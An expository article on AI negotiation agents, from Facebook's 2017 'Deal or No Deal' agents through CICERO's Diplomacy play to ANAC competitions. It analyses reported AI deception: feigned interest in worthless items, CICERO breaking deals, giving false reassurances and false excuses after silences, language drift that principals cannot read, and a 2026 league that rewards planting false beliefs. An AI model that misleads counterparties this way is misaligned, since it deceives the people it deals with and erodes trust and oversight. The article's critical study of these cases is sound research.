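# AI negotiation agents in practice, from "Deal or No Deal?" to CICERO and language-model negotiators

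## Bargaining through an agent, and Facebook's 2017 experiment

A negotiation agent is a program that makes, answers and accepts offers on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other side, called the counterparty, may be a person or another program. Some agents exchange offers in a fixed format, such as a price and a delivery date. Others, such as CICERO, Meta's 2022 player of the board game Diplomacy, bargain in ordinary sentences.

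People had estate agents, lawyers and union officials bargain for them long before programs could, and the arrangement is much the same. The principal, the party being represented, has private values, meaning the counterparty cannot see how much each possible outcome is worth to the principal. The agent's instructions cover some or all of these values and set limits on what it may accept. The most important limit is the reservation value, which is how much the principal would get without a deal. The agent should not accept a deal worth less than that.

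Giving an agent strict limits can strengthen a negotiator's position. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but whose agent may pay no more than $16,000. If the seller knows about this limit and knows that nobody can change it in time, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller has made the same kind of commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one.

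### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook (now Meta) and Georgia Tech reduced bargaining to a small game. Two players saw the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and had to divide it by exchanging written messages. Each player also had a different, private list of point values, under which the whole pool was worth exactly 10. Every object had some value to at least one player, and the values never allowed both players to score 10. After ten turns the players could give up, in which case both scored zero. They also scored zero if, at the end, they entered different versions of what they had agreed. Each player's reservation value, the score they would get without a deal, was therefore zero, so even a one-point deal was better than none.

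This is multi-issue bargaining, in which the parties bargain over several things they value differently, so trades can benefit both. In one game, the pool held a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to one player, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. To the other player, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. If the first player takes the book and the hat and the second takes the balls, they score 10 and 6. That deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other split improves one player's score without lowering the other's.

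In this game, a list of values stands in for the principal, which is a big simplification. The agent has complete instructions in six numbers (how many there are of each type of object, and what each is worth), so it never has to work out what its principal would like or go back and ask.

### How the agents worked

Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 dialogues between people playing the game. The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They reached a deal in 80.1% of the dialogues, and the average score was 6.0.

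The researchers trained a recurrent neural network on these dialogues. This kind of network reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Given one player's six numbers and the conversation so far, it learned to predict the next word, whichever player wrote it. Another part of the network read the finished conversation and predicted the split. The resulting program imitated a Mechanical Turk worker. It wrote fluent English but bargained badly because it compromised too readily. One cause was that there are only a few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a new one, so "yes" is often the most likely reply. A program trained to imitate people tends to choose likely replies, even when a counteroffer would get it a better deal.

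The researchers tried two remedies. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and gets a numerical reward for good results. One copy of the imitator learned by practising against a second copy that stayed fixed, a form of self-play (training against copies or versions of itself). After each conversation, the learner's reward was its score minus its average score so far. A positive reward made every word it had written slightly more likely in future, and a negative one made them slightly less likely, with the largest adjustments for words near the end. Training ran for 4,086 simulated conversations.

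The other remedy did its work at the moment of writing a message. A rollout is a simulated continuation of a conversation, used to estimate how well a candidate message will turn out. At each turn the agent drafted 10 candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation 5 times for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected reward. In symbols, the score of a candidate message *u* was

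R(*u*) = average over the simulated continuations of r(*o*) × p(*o*),

where *o* is the split at the end of the simulated conversation, r(*o*) is the number of points it gives the agent, and p(*o*) is the probability that the network assigns to that split given the conversation. The weighting by p(*o*) is there because a muddled ending, in which the two sides record different splits, pays nothing.

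The same network wrote both sides of these simulated conversations, and it was given only the agent's own values. The simulated partner therefore resembled a typical Mechanical Turk worker with no particular preferences, rather than the actual person on the other side. Meta researchers have since found a way to drop the simulation. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) still score a candidate message by the reward it should eventually bring, but they train a network on logged conversations to predict that reward directly. They use its predictions to improve an agent in six negotiation games.

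### Results against people

Lewis and colleagues then had four versions of the agent bargain with Mechanical Turk workers, in scenarios that were not used in training. They told the workers that the other player was human, and few seemed to realize that it wasn't. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and a failed negotiation counts as zero in the first two score columns.

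| Agent | Agent's score, all games | Person's score, all games | Agent's score, agreed deals only | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Both methods | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

The agent with both methods was the only one to outscore the people it played, by 4.6 to 4.2. Its deals were very good, averaging 8.0 points, but it failed to reach one in more than four games out of ten. A principal receives only the agent's points, and gains nothing if the counterparty has fewer. On that measure the best choice was the agent with rollouts alone, which averaged 5.2 despite losing narrowly to its human partners. To match that score at 8.0 points a deal, the agent with both methods would have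 needed to reach a deal in 65% of its negotiations. It did no better than plain imitation, which averaged 4.7, though Lewis and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so the difference of a tenth of a point may well be noise.

Facebook described this result more favorably in its June 2017 announcement, which claimed that the performance of its best agent "matched that of human negotiators" because it got better deals about as often as worse ones. That is a fair comparison between the agent and the people it negotiated with, but it leaves out that people bargaining with each other reached a deal 80.1% of the time, with an average score of 6.0.

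Many negotiations failed because the agent with both methods tended to repeat the same demand in slightly different words, and people often preferred zero points to giving in. The agent also had longer conversations than the imitator (7.2 turns against 5.3). Its persistence worked well against the imitator, where it won by 8.3 to 4.2 and closed 94.4% of its deals. The agent had practised only against the imitator, which rarely walked away, so neither the training nor the rollouts realistically reflected the risk of losing a deal through stubbornness.

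Schelling's argument suggests a further reason. A commitment helps only if the other side can see it, and these workers thought they were dealing with another worker, who could back down at any moment, so they had no reason to treat any demand as final. Money may have mattered too. The workers who supplied the training dialogues earned $0.15 for each one and a $0.05 bonus only for a maximal score, so a deal worth 6 points paid them no more than no deal. If the test games paid on the same terms, workers lost no money by refusing such a deal with an irritating partner.

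Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) later used the same game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model already old at the time, play 500 games, kept the conversations with above-average scores, retrained the model on them, and repeated this up to ten times. Against people, who earned $0.20 per point, the model's average score rose from 0.8 to 4.9 and its agreement rate from 13.3% to 76.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from closing more deals. Excluding failed games, scores against people did not rise with training (the correlation was −0.04). Facebook's training had the opposite effect, producing better deals but fewer of them, so the average score alone would not have shown what the agent had learned in either experiment.

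### The worthless books

Lewis and colleagues' most famous claim about the 2017 experiment is that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They included one dialogue as an example.

The pool held four books, two hats and a ball. For the agent, which used both methods, each hat was worth 5 and everything else was worth nothing. For the person, each book was worth 1, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else, including the four books that were worthless to it. The person refused, saying the ball was not going to give them anything. The agent then asked for only the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted, which gave the agent 10 points and the person 6.

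It looks like an old trick, in which a negotiator shows interest in something worthless and then gives it up as though it were a sacrifice. Nobody programmed the trick, but the scoring of messages could produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is choosing between two opening messages and simulates five continuations of each. The first message asks for the hats and offers everything else. Two continuations end with the agent holding both hats, worth 10, and three with the hats shared, worth 5, for an average of 7. The second message asks for the hats and the books, which are worthless to the agent. The simulated partner objects, and the agent gives up the books. Four continuations end with the agent holding both hats and one with the hats shared, for an average of 9, so the agent sends the second message. This only requires the simulated partner to be more likely to agree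 after winning a concession, which it will be if the workers in the training dialogues were.

The reward depends only on the final split, not on whether the agent's messages are true. Asking for the books therefore carries no penalty, and a misleading message scores higher than an honest one if it leads to a better split. Lewis and colleagues noted that their human players were generally honest, so an agent trained only to imitate them is unlikely to send a deceptive message, but that such a message may still earn a high reward.

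The mechanism is sound, but the evidence that it was at work is much weaker. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no rate for either the trained agents or the imitator they started from, so we can't tell whether training made the behaviour more common. People also make inflated opening demands, and an imitator of people will make some too. The only plainly false statement in the printed dialogue is the person's, since the ball was actually worth 2 points to them.

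The example also doesn't show that the feint helped the agent. Giving one side the two hats and the other side the rest is the obvious trade, and it yields a combined 16 points, more than any other split. An agent that had asked for the hats straight away might have got them. In the game described above with the book, the hat and the three balls, a real one from the same paper, the same kind of agent immediately asked for exactly the two things it valued. It held out through one refusal and also finished 10 to 6. Testing whether feints help would require replaying the same scenarios without the feint, which Lewis and colleagues did not do.

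Whether the agent's apparent interest in the books was deceptive depends partly on the definition. Under a broad definition, an agent deceives when it gives the counterparty a false belief that serves the agent's goal. The person may have come away believing that the agent cared about the books, but nobody asked them. Some definitions also require intention, which is even harder to establish here because the agent carried no plan from one turn to the next. It drafted and scored new candidate messages each turn, and the later "sacrifice" existed, at most, in some of the continuations it had simulated before its opening message.

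A less famous habit of the same agents seems to me better evidence that this kind of scoring favours misleading messages.

The agents often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues class this as a failure of coherence, but they explain it as a result of the training data. In their account, messages that open this way usually come at the end of the training dialogues, where partners rarely keep haggling, so the simulations predict that the offer will succeed.

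Later work has sometimes stated the 2017 finding more firmly than the paper did. Liao and colleagues say it found that self-play increased the rate of lying, and contrast this with their own result, in which the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% over training. The 2017 paper reports no rate of lying. The newer measure also combines lies about point values with impossible offers and proposals that contradict what the players had just agreed, and it would not count a bid for worthless books.

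Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested eight recent models in seven bargaining games, including Deal or No Deal, and measured how often agents presented a principal's flexible wish as a fixed limit. This is Schelling's commitment tactic, except that the principal has made no commitment. Agents used it in 2.9% of runs when they worked from written instructions alone, and in 17.4% when they could also consult their principal, played by another model. The tactic had almost no correlation with payout (0.08). More extreme opening offers were correlated with higher payouts (0.39), which lends some support to the idea that asking for too much at the start can help, though a correlation across seven different games cannot establish what happened with the books.

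### The "invented language"

The experiment became famous in the summer of 2017, when newspapers and broadcasters reported that Facebook had hurriedly shut its chatbots down after they invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) cites, among other examples, a British tabloid that asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian television channel that announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

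The story is partly true. "Deal or No Deal?" reports that when both copies of the imitator learned, their messages drifted away from human language, so Lewis and colleagues kept the second copy fixed. The drift occurred because the reward counted only points, which is also why it allowed feints. If two programs change together, any code they come to share earns as many points as English does. In one of the printed exchanges, an agent repeated "to me" over and over after the words "balls have zero". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. With a fixed partner that has learned only from human dialogues, an agent gains nothing by using such a code. As a second safeguard, the researchers followed every four rounds of reinforcement learning with one round of training on the human dialogues.

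When the fact-checking site Snopes asked Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, about the shutdown, he replied, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had stopped some early runs because it was trying to build programs that could talk to people, and had continued with a changed set-up. The Independent described the company as shutting down the chats, but also reported that fear was not the reason.

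The drift was real, and it matters for delegation because a principal cannot check an agent whose messages are unreadable. But it does not seem inevitable. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, the same model played both sides and changed with every round, without human dialogues from the game to keep its language stable, and people could still bargain with the result. The conversations became shorter, though, and their vocabulary narrower. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for a private code to form, or that a model that starts with a better grasp of language is less likely to lose it.

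## CICERO: negotiating with people in Diplomacy

Five years after the experiment with books, hats and balls, Meta had an agent for Diplomacy, a board game in which players can break any deal they make. The game is set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each command the armies and fleets of one power, such as France or Turkey, and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn begins with private one-to-one conversations, and then all the players submit their orders simultaneously. When two equally strong forces try to enter the same region, neither gets it, so a player usually needs another player's units to support an advance. Players often learn that a promise has been broken only when they are attacked.

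CICERO's developers, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, published their results in *Science* in December 2022 as *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They included Mike Lewis, who had led the 2017 experiment. The team did not rely on self-play alone, partly because Lewis and others had seen agents drift away from English. Another reason was that an earlier Meta agent had taught itself superhuman play in two-player versions of Diplomacy without messages, but did badly in games with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect of each other.

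### From a plan to a message

CICERO had separate parts for talking and planning. The talking part was a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 40,408 games played on webDiplomacy, with almost 13 million messages between them. It learned to predict what one player would write to another, given the board, the recent moves and all of the sender's conversations.

A model trained only in this way would imitate people, as the 2017 imitator did. The researchers steered it with intents, which are sets of planned moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to. Each message is based on one intent. For example, if CICERO is playing Italy and the intent has Italy moving into Bulgaria with Austria's support, the model will probably ask Austria for that support.

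The old games didn't record players' intents, so the researchers had another model label each message with the moves that its sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation stopped there. Lies complicated this step because a liar's real moves don't match the message. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they left the most suspicious 5% of turns out of the labelling model's training. They rated a turn as more suspicious if the other player was more likely to begin the next one with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The labels then matched the content of 97% of messages in a small test. A human lie would therefore usually get a label that matched its words, and the dialogue model learned to write messages that matched whatever moves it was given.

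During play, those moves came from a planner, which began by predicting what everyone else would do. For each possible set of orders *a*, it used the rule

predicted probability of *a* ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ).

Here τ(*a*) is how likely a human would be to play *a* after this conversation, and Q(*a*) is that player's expected final score from playing *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average is one seventh, or about 0.143. A higher λ gives human habit more weight relative to self-interest. Suppose τ gives an ally a 90% chance of keeping a promise, and breaking it would raise the ally's expected score by 0.01. The planner then predicts about a 10% chance of betrayal when λ is 0.3, about 23% when it is 0.01, and nearly 100% when it is 0.001. CICERO mixed six settings of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, which it adjusted to the position, so its predictions allowed for both loyal and opportunistic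 players. It did not try to classify individual messages as lies.

For its own move, CICERO chose the *a* that maximised

u(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003,

where u(*a*) is its expected score against the moves it predicts. Take an illustrative case in which keeping a promise has a τ of 0.9 and breaking it has a τ of 0.1. The second term favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × (log 0.9 − log 0.1), which is about 0.0066. If breaking the promise adds more than that to the expected score, CICERO breaks it. Even if people in this position kept such promises 99% of the time, the threshold would rise only to about 0.014.

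So CICERO's own messages did little more than break ties between moves of similar value. A human player would also worry about losing an ally's trust for the rest of the game, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not model how its messages affected relationships beyond the current turn. The network that estimated u took the board and recent moves as input, but no messages, so its estimates could reflect the harm from a betrayal only as far as those moves revealed the betrayal.

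The planner gave the dialogue model CICERO's intended move and the plausible partner move that would help CICERO most. The model then drafted messages, which several filters checked. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and together rejected 53% of drafts in league games. Another filter screened for messages that contradicted the plan. A third filter estimated how the recipient would respond to each of eight drafts and, when the differences were large enough to matter, discarded the three that were worst for CICERO. The planner reran whenever CICERO sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn CICERO played its latest plan.

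### Forty anonymous games

Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second.

CICERO's opponents did not know during a game that one of the players was an AI. The website where they played tells users that the site takes part in AI research, but the researchers revealed CICERO's participation only after the study, when they also asked players for consent to publish their conversations. Brown and colleagues say they waited because they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human and because they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players said they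 had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

This is a good reason for an experimenter to hide that the agent is an AI, but it limits what we can conclude about delegation from the result. The score shows how the agent does when counterparties take it for a person, and a firm that has to disclose its agent can't count on them doing so. Bakhtin and colleagues also suspect that the time pressure helped CICERO, because people in a hurry make similar mistakes and so its errors stood out less.

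### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and concluded nearly the opposite, accusing CICERO of breaking deals, premeditated deception and telling a plain lie. They use the broad definition of deception, which does not require intention, but count only false beliefs that an AI causes systematically.

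The charge that CICERO broke deals is the easiest to accept. As France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. These cases fit the developers' definition of honesty, which was that a message matched CICERO's plan when it was sent. But the plan could change with the next message, and the planner gave at most a small bonus for keeping an earlier promise. Promises about later turns were tied even more loosely to its planning. To save time, CICERO planned only the current turn and took its intended moves for later turns from a model that imitated human players, so an agreement to stay out of a region for good came mostly from imitation.

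I don't think the developers' standard is the one that matters to a counterparty, who has to rely on the orders at the end of the turn.

When the Russian player asked about the attack, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first. This reply is weak evidence of why CICERO attacked, although Park and colleagues treat it as CICERO explaining its deception. The dialogue model wrote the reply, and Bakhtin and colleagues say they could not control well how it explained CICERO's actions.

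The charge of premeditation is based on a game in which CICERO, again playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend England if anyone moved in there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it reassured England after agreeing to the invasion.

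That order of events is strong evidence that the assurance was false when CICERO gave it. It doesn't establish that CICERO planned a fake alliance, because its design could have produced such a message in other ways. An intent lists moves and can't represent a promise that depends on what another player does. The dialogue model also had access to the conversation with Germany, and it had learned from people, who often reassure a player they are about to attack. The filter for contradictions could have missed the message too, since it caught 65% of the contradictory messages in a test that contained only 20 of them. The filter for strategic value may even have favored the message, because it scored each draft by how well CICERO's planned move would do against the recipient's likely response. A reassurance to England would score much better than a warning.

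As far as the published design shows, no part of CICERO stored a plan to deceive England over several turns, but the system could still favour messages that had the same effect. Under Park and colleagues' definition, that counts as deception if it happened regularly. If deception requires intention, the case is unproven, and the intent behind the message to England would be better evidence of that than the transcript.

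The plain lie, which has less to do with negotiation, came after CICERO went offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown and colleagues knew that the dialogue model invented personal details, because players in the training data chat about their lives. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent this, but the message got through. An honest answer would have revealed that CICERO was an AI, which the study was designed to conceal.

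Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the CICERO team, later described a habit that seems to me more damaging than any of the three charges. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes his account, which is not a formal reply from Meta. Zijlstra says CICERO generally did not lie about its plans, and that this was strategic, since players who lie often lose the trust of others. When it was about to act against someone, it usually stopped writing to them. Then, particularly if it was still working with that player, it quite often opened the next turn by apologising for not seeing their message in time. Players often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept cooperating.

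The excuse was false, since CICERO replanned after every message it received. It was also repeated and useful, so it fits Park and colleagues' definition better than the remark about the girlfriend. Zijlstra assumes that CICERO picked it up from people, who often give this excuse after a silence. That seems right, because CICERO's reinforcement learning involved moves but not messages. The 2017 agents may have learned to feign interest because their words were rewarded, but CICERO misled people without such a reward.

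His explanation of the silence is harder to reconcile with the published design. He says the strategic filter rejected every draft, but Brown and colleagues describe a filter that always passed five out of eight. The other filters, or the separate model that controlled whether CICERO wrote to a player at all, may have blocked those five.

### Counting broken promises

Transcripts can show that CICERO misled people, but not whether it did so more than a human player would. When Park and colleagues' paper appeared in *Patterns*, Courthouse News quoted Park saying that Meta's AI had become "a master of deception". In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared CICERO with human players and found that the humans broke their word more often.

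The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people, and CICERO played the remaining powers. This time everyone knew that AI was taking part. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and they marked every message they sent or received as true or a lie. A program then translated messages into moves. It counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move and did not order it, and a successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

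| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this count, people broke commitments to each other twice as often as CICERO broke commitments to them. But CICERO also wrote about twice as many messages, many of which may have promised nothing. Wongkamjan and colleagues' totals work out to nearly equal rates per player per game, about 1.3 broken commitments for CICERO and 1.4 for a person. The counts are also rough, because only about half of the messages the program flagged were real broken commitments.

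A bigger problem with using these figures to defend CICERO is that the program compared specific promised moves with the orders for that turn, which is exactly where Meta had worked to keep CICERO consistent. It could not detect a false promise of alliance, and it did not check for silence before an attack or a false excuse afterwards.

Human players marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges, catching only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. People also admitted telling CICERO 273 lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both totals by all the messages people sent, which makes lying to CICERO look six times as common. Dividing each total by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives admitted-lie rates of about 5.3% for messages to CICERO and 2.0% for messages to people, which is still a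 large difference. A principal whose agent is recognisably an AI may have to expect more lies from the other side.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled. It also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers, which is better evidence of its strength than the number of wins.

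CICERO's messages seem to have contributed little to its results. In 180 games among copies of CICERO, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three copies send messages and kept the other four silent. Some of the copies that sent messages had full use of language, some could write only about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Limiting messages to moves worked best, but it added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

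This doesn't show that talking is useless against people, because CICERO was unusually hard to influence. Brown and colleagues had already found that sending CICERO more messages made almost no difference to results, whereas agents that stayed silent did poorly against programs imitating human players. Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO knew what moves to make but "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". People persuaded each other more than twice as often as they persuaded CICERO.

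### Language models at the same table

General-purpose language models can now play full Diplomacy without CICERO's specialised training or planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that even small models can finish a game, and that the models tested broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support or join an attack. They kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral, which are easier to keep. These rates aren't directly comparable with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. The opponents were also mostly two small models, which may have been easy to betray.

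Negotiation did not always help. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1, a strong planner for its time, finished with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate. More than 98% of the models' messages matched their stated objectives, but the models tended to repeat simple patterns of communication even after a betrayal. Newer models are less clumsy. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (November 2026), Patel described them playing Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret team has to mislead everyone else. They coordinated bluffs and sometimes uncovered each other's conspiracies, though Patel still saw limits in their long-term strategy.

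*Should I Trust You?* (2025) used CICERO to detect lies, partly by comparing the moves a player proposes with those CICERO predicts. But *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that giving language models the negotiation messages barely improved their predictions of other players' orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted better with messages, but it also improved when the researchers blanked out the messages' text, so at least some of the gain came from something other than what the players had written.

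## Competitions and simulated tournaments

CICERO was a single design that played a few dozen games with people. Competitions put many designs through thousands of negotiations under the same rules, which makes it easier to see what separates a good agent from a bad one. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010.

### Offers under a deadline

Most ANAC agents exchange offers without any conversation. Each agent has a utility function that scores every possible deal by how good it is for the principal. The agent knows its own utilities and reservation value but not the counterparty's. One agent makes an opening offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until they agree or the deadline passes.

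A classic agent has three parts. The bidding strategy determines what to offer. The opponent model estimates what the counterparty wants, usually from its offers. For example, if a supplier insists on late delivery in every offer but is flexible on price, delivery probably matters more to the supplier than price. The acceptance strategy determines when to accept, for example when the counterparty's offer is at least as good for the agent as the one it was about to make.

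Many bidding strategies lower the agent's demands as the deadline approaches. A common rule is

target(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *m*) × *t*^(1/*e*),

where *t* is the share of the time that has gone, from 0 to 1, and *m* is the lowest utility the agent will accept. The target is the utility it demands at that moment, and 1 is its best possible deal. The number *e* sets the pace. With *m* = 0.5, the demands fall like this:

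| Time gone | Slow (*e* = 0.2) | Steady (*e* = 1) | Fast (*e* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Researchers call the slow version Boulware, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to budge.

Suppose two agents following this rule are dividing a sum of money, and each would accept as little as 30%. Two slow agents agree on an equal split after about 93% of the time has passed. A slow agent and a fast one agree after about 86%, and the slow one gets 68% of the money. In this example, conceding slowly wins a larger share from a fast agent and only delays the deal with another slow one. This depends on both sides staying until the end, and people who negotiated with Facebook's stubborn agent in 2017 often left early.

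ANAC's test runs for 2026 show both the benefit and the risk of conceding late, as a Boulware agent does. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) lists a March run of 448 negotiations in which a Boulware agent scored 4,686, a steady conceder 4,511 and a fast one 4,173. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) covers a May run in which the Boulware agent had the highest average of five agents, 5,075, but scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations. The organisers' default agent averaged slightly less, 4,862, and never scored below 446. The Boulware agent might suit a firm that makes hundreds of small purchases, but someone selling their only house would probably want the default agent.

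Simple rules remain competitive with more elaborate methods. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a league in which one agent negotiated with several counterparties in turn and its score depended on the combination of deals. A job hunter, for instance, talks to several employers and keeps only the best offer. Two agents tied for first place. RUFL searched ahead through a tree of possible later deals. SAC Agent ignored later deals and followed a time-based concession strategy, using reinforcement learning to decide how fast to concede.

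The same competition has a supply-chain league, where agents run simulated factories, buying materials and selling products for profit. For the second year in a row, the winners relied more on rules of thumb about the business than on complex models of their counterparties. The winner of the harder track set minimum prices from its expected manufacturing and storage costs, so that every contract would add to profit. In the simpler track, the 2024 winner again had the highest score in 2025, although in earlier years every finalist beat the previous champion.

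### A point for misleading the other side

In 2026 the league for pairs of agents rewarded agents for misleading each other as well as for the deal they reached. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) explains the task with an example in which Anna and Bart divide a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If they bargain openly, Anna might get the cherries and Bart the bananas, with the apples split equally. But if Anna knows what Bart likes, she can pretend that bananas are her favourite too, then give them up in return for all the apples and cherries, which Bart thinks is generous.

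Facebook's agent may have played the same trick with the worthless books. The trick is riskier here, because agents that exchange only offers can fake a preference only by making an offer. Anna has to ask for the bananas, and Bart might agree.

The first part of an agent's score is its advantage: the utility of the deal minus its reservation value, divided by the most it could have gained. This is 1 for its best possible deal and 0 for no deal. The two agents also divide one extra point. Each must produce an estimate of the other's utilities, and the organisers compare its ranking of the possible deals with the true ranking. Their measure, the Kendall rank correlation, is 1 when the order is right, −1 when it is exactly reversed and about 0 for a random guess. They convert it to an accuracy between 0 and 1,

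τ = (1 + correlation) / 2,

and agent A's share of the extra point is

τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B)),

where τ(A) is the accuracy of A's estimate of B and τ(B) the accuracy of B's estimate of A.

Suppose A's accuracy is 0.8. If B infers A's preferences perfectly, A gets 0.44 of the point. If A hides its preferences so well that B can only guess, A gets 0.62. If A gets B to believe the exact reverse of the truth, A gets the whole point. Under this formula, A therefore scores higher by planting a false belief than by keeping its preferences secret.

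In this league, unlike in the 2017 experiment or CICERO's games, the counterparty's belief is recorded as numbers that the organisers can check. The extra point still isn't a clean measure of deception, because an agent also earns more of it by having a good opponent model or by meeting a counterparty with a bad one.

ANAC announced the winners in Bremen in August 2026. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) displays the last leaderboard of the practice season, where ChangAgent led the 40 entries with 5,154, just ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092. ChangAgent came first in three of the last five practice tournaments and AgentNexus_2.0 in the other two. The scores combine the deal with the extra point, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the leaders got better deals by misleading other agents or simply collected the extra point.

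The figures in ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* suggest that many negotiations went badly. The scores fit a scale on which 10,000 represents a perfect deal plus the whole extra point. On that scale, an agent that gained nothing from the deal and took half the point would score 2,500. Fifteen agents had median scores between 2,500 and 3,000. This could easily happen if all the agents hid their preferences and conceded slowly, because neither side could find the trades that would benefit both.

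At least four of the 40 entries in that tournament agreed to a deal worth less to their principal than no deal. A total below zero shows this, because an agent's share of the extra point can't be negative. One of these entries, Agent360, had a better median than the agent in seventh place but finished 36th, with a worst score of −18,800. The agents knew their own reservation values, so missing information doesn't explain these deals. Some may have been bluffs that the counterparty accepted.

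### Adding words and people

ANAC also has a league in which agents bargain with people and send text with their offers. Under ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), the organisers rank agents by the utility they achieve and evaluate how their human partners perceive them. If there are many entries, the agents first face language models that imitate people with different personalities. The best human negotiators win prizes, which gives them a reason to care about the deal. The organisers tried out negotiations with people at the 2025 conference, where attendees took part in 1,456.

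ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) lists separate 2026 awards for individual advantage and for partners' opinions. This seems sensible, because a buyer who must deal with the same supplier next year may care about both.

In a competition organised by researchers at MIT, entrants from more than 40 countries built negotiation agents by writing and refining prompts, which are plain-language instructions for a language model. They wrote no code for offers or concessions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. The competition was modelled on two famous tournaments by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. MIT Sloan describes a round robin in which the agents played one another across several scenarios, from a simple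 sale to contracts with many issues.

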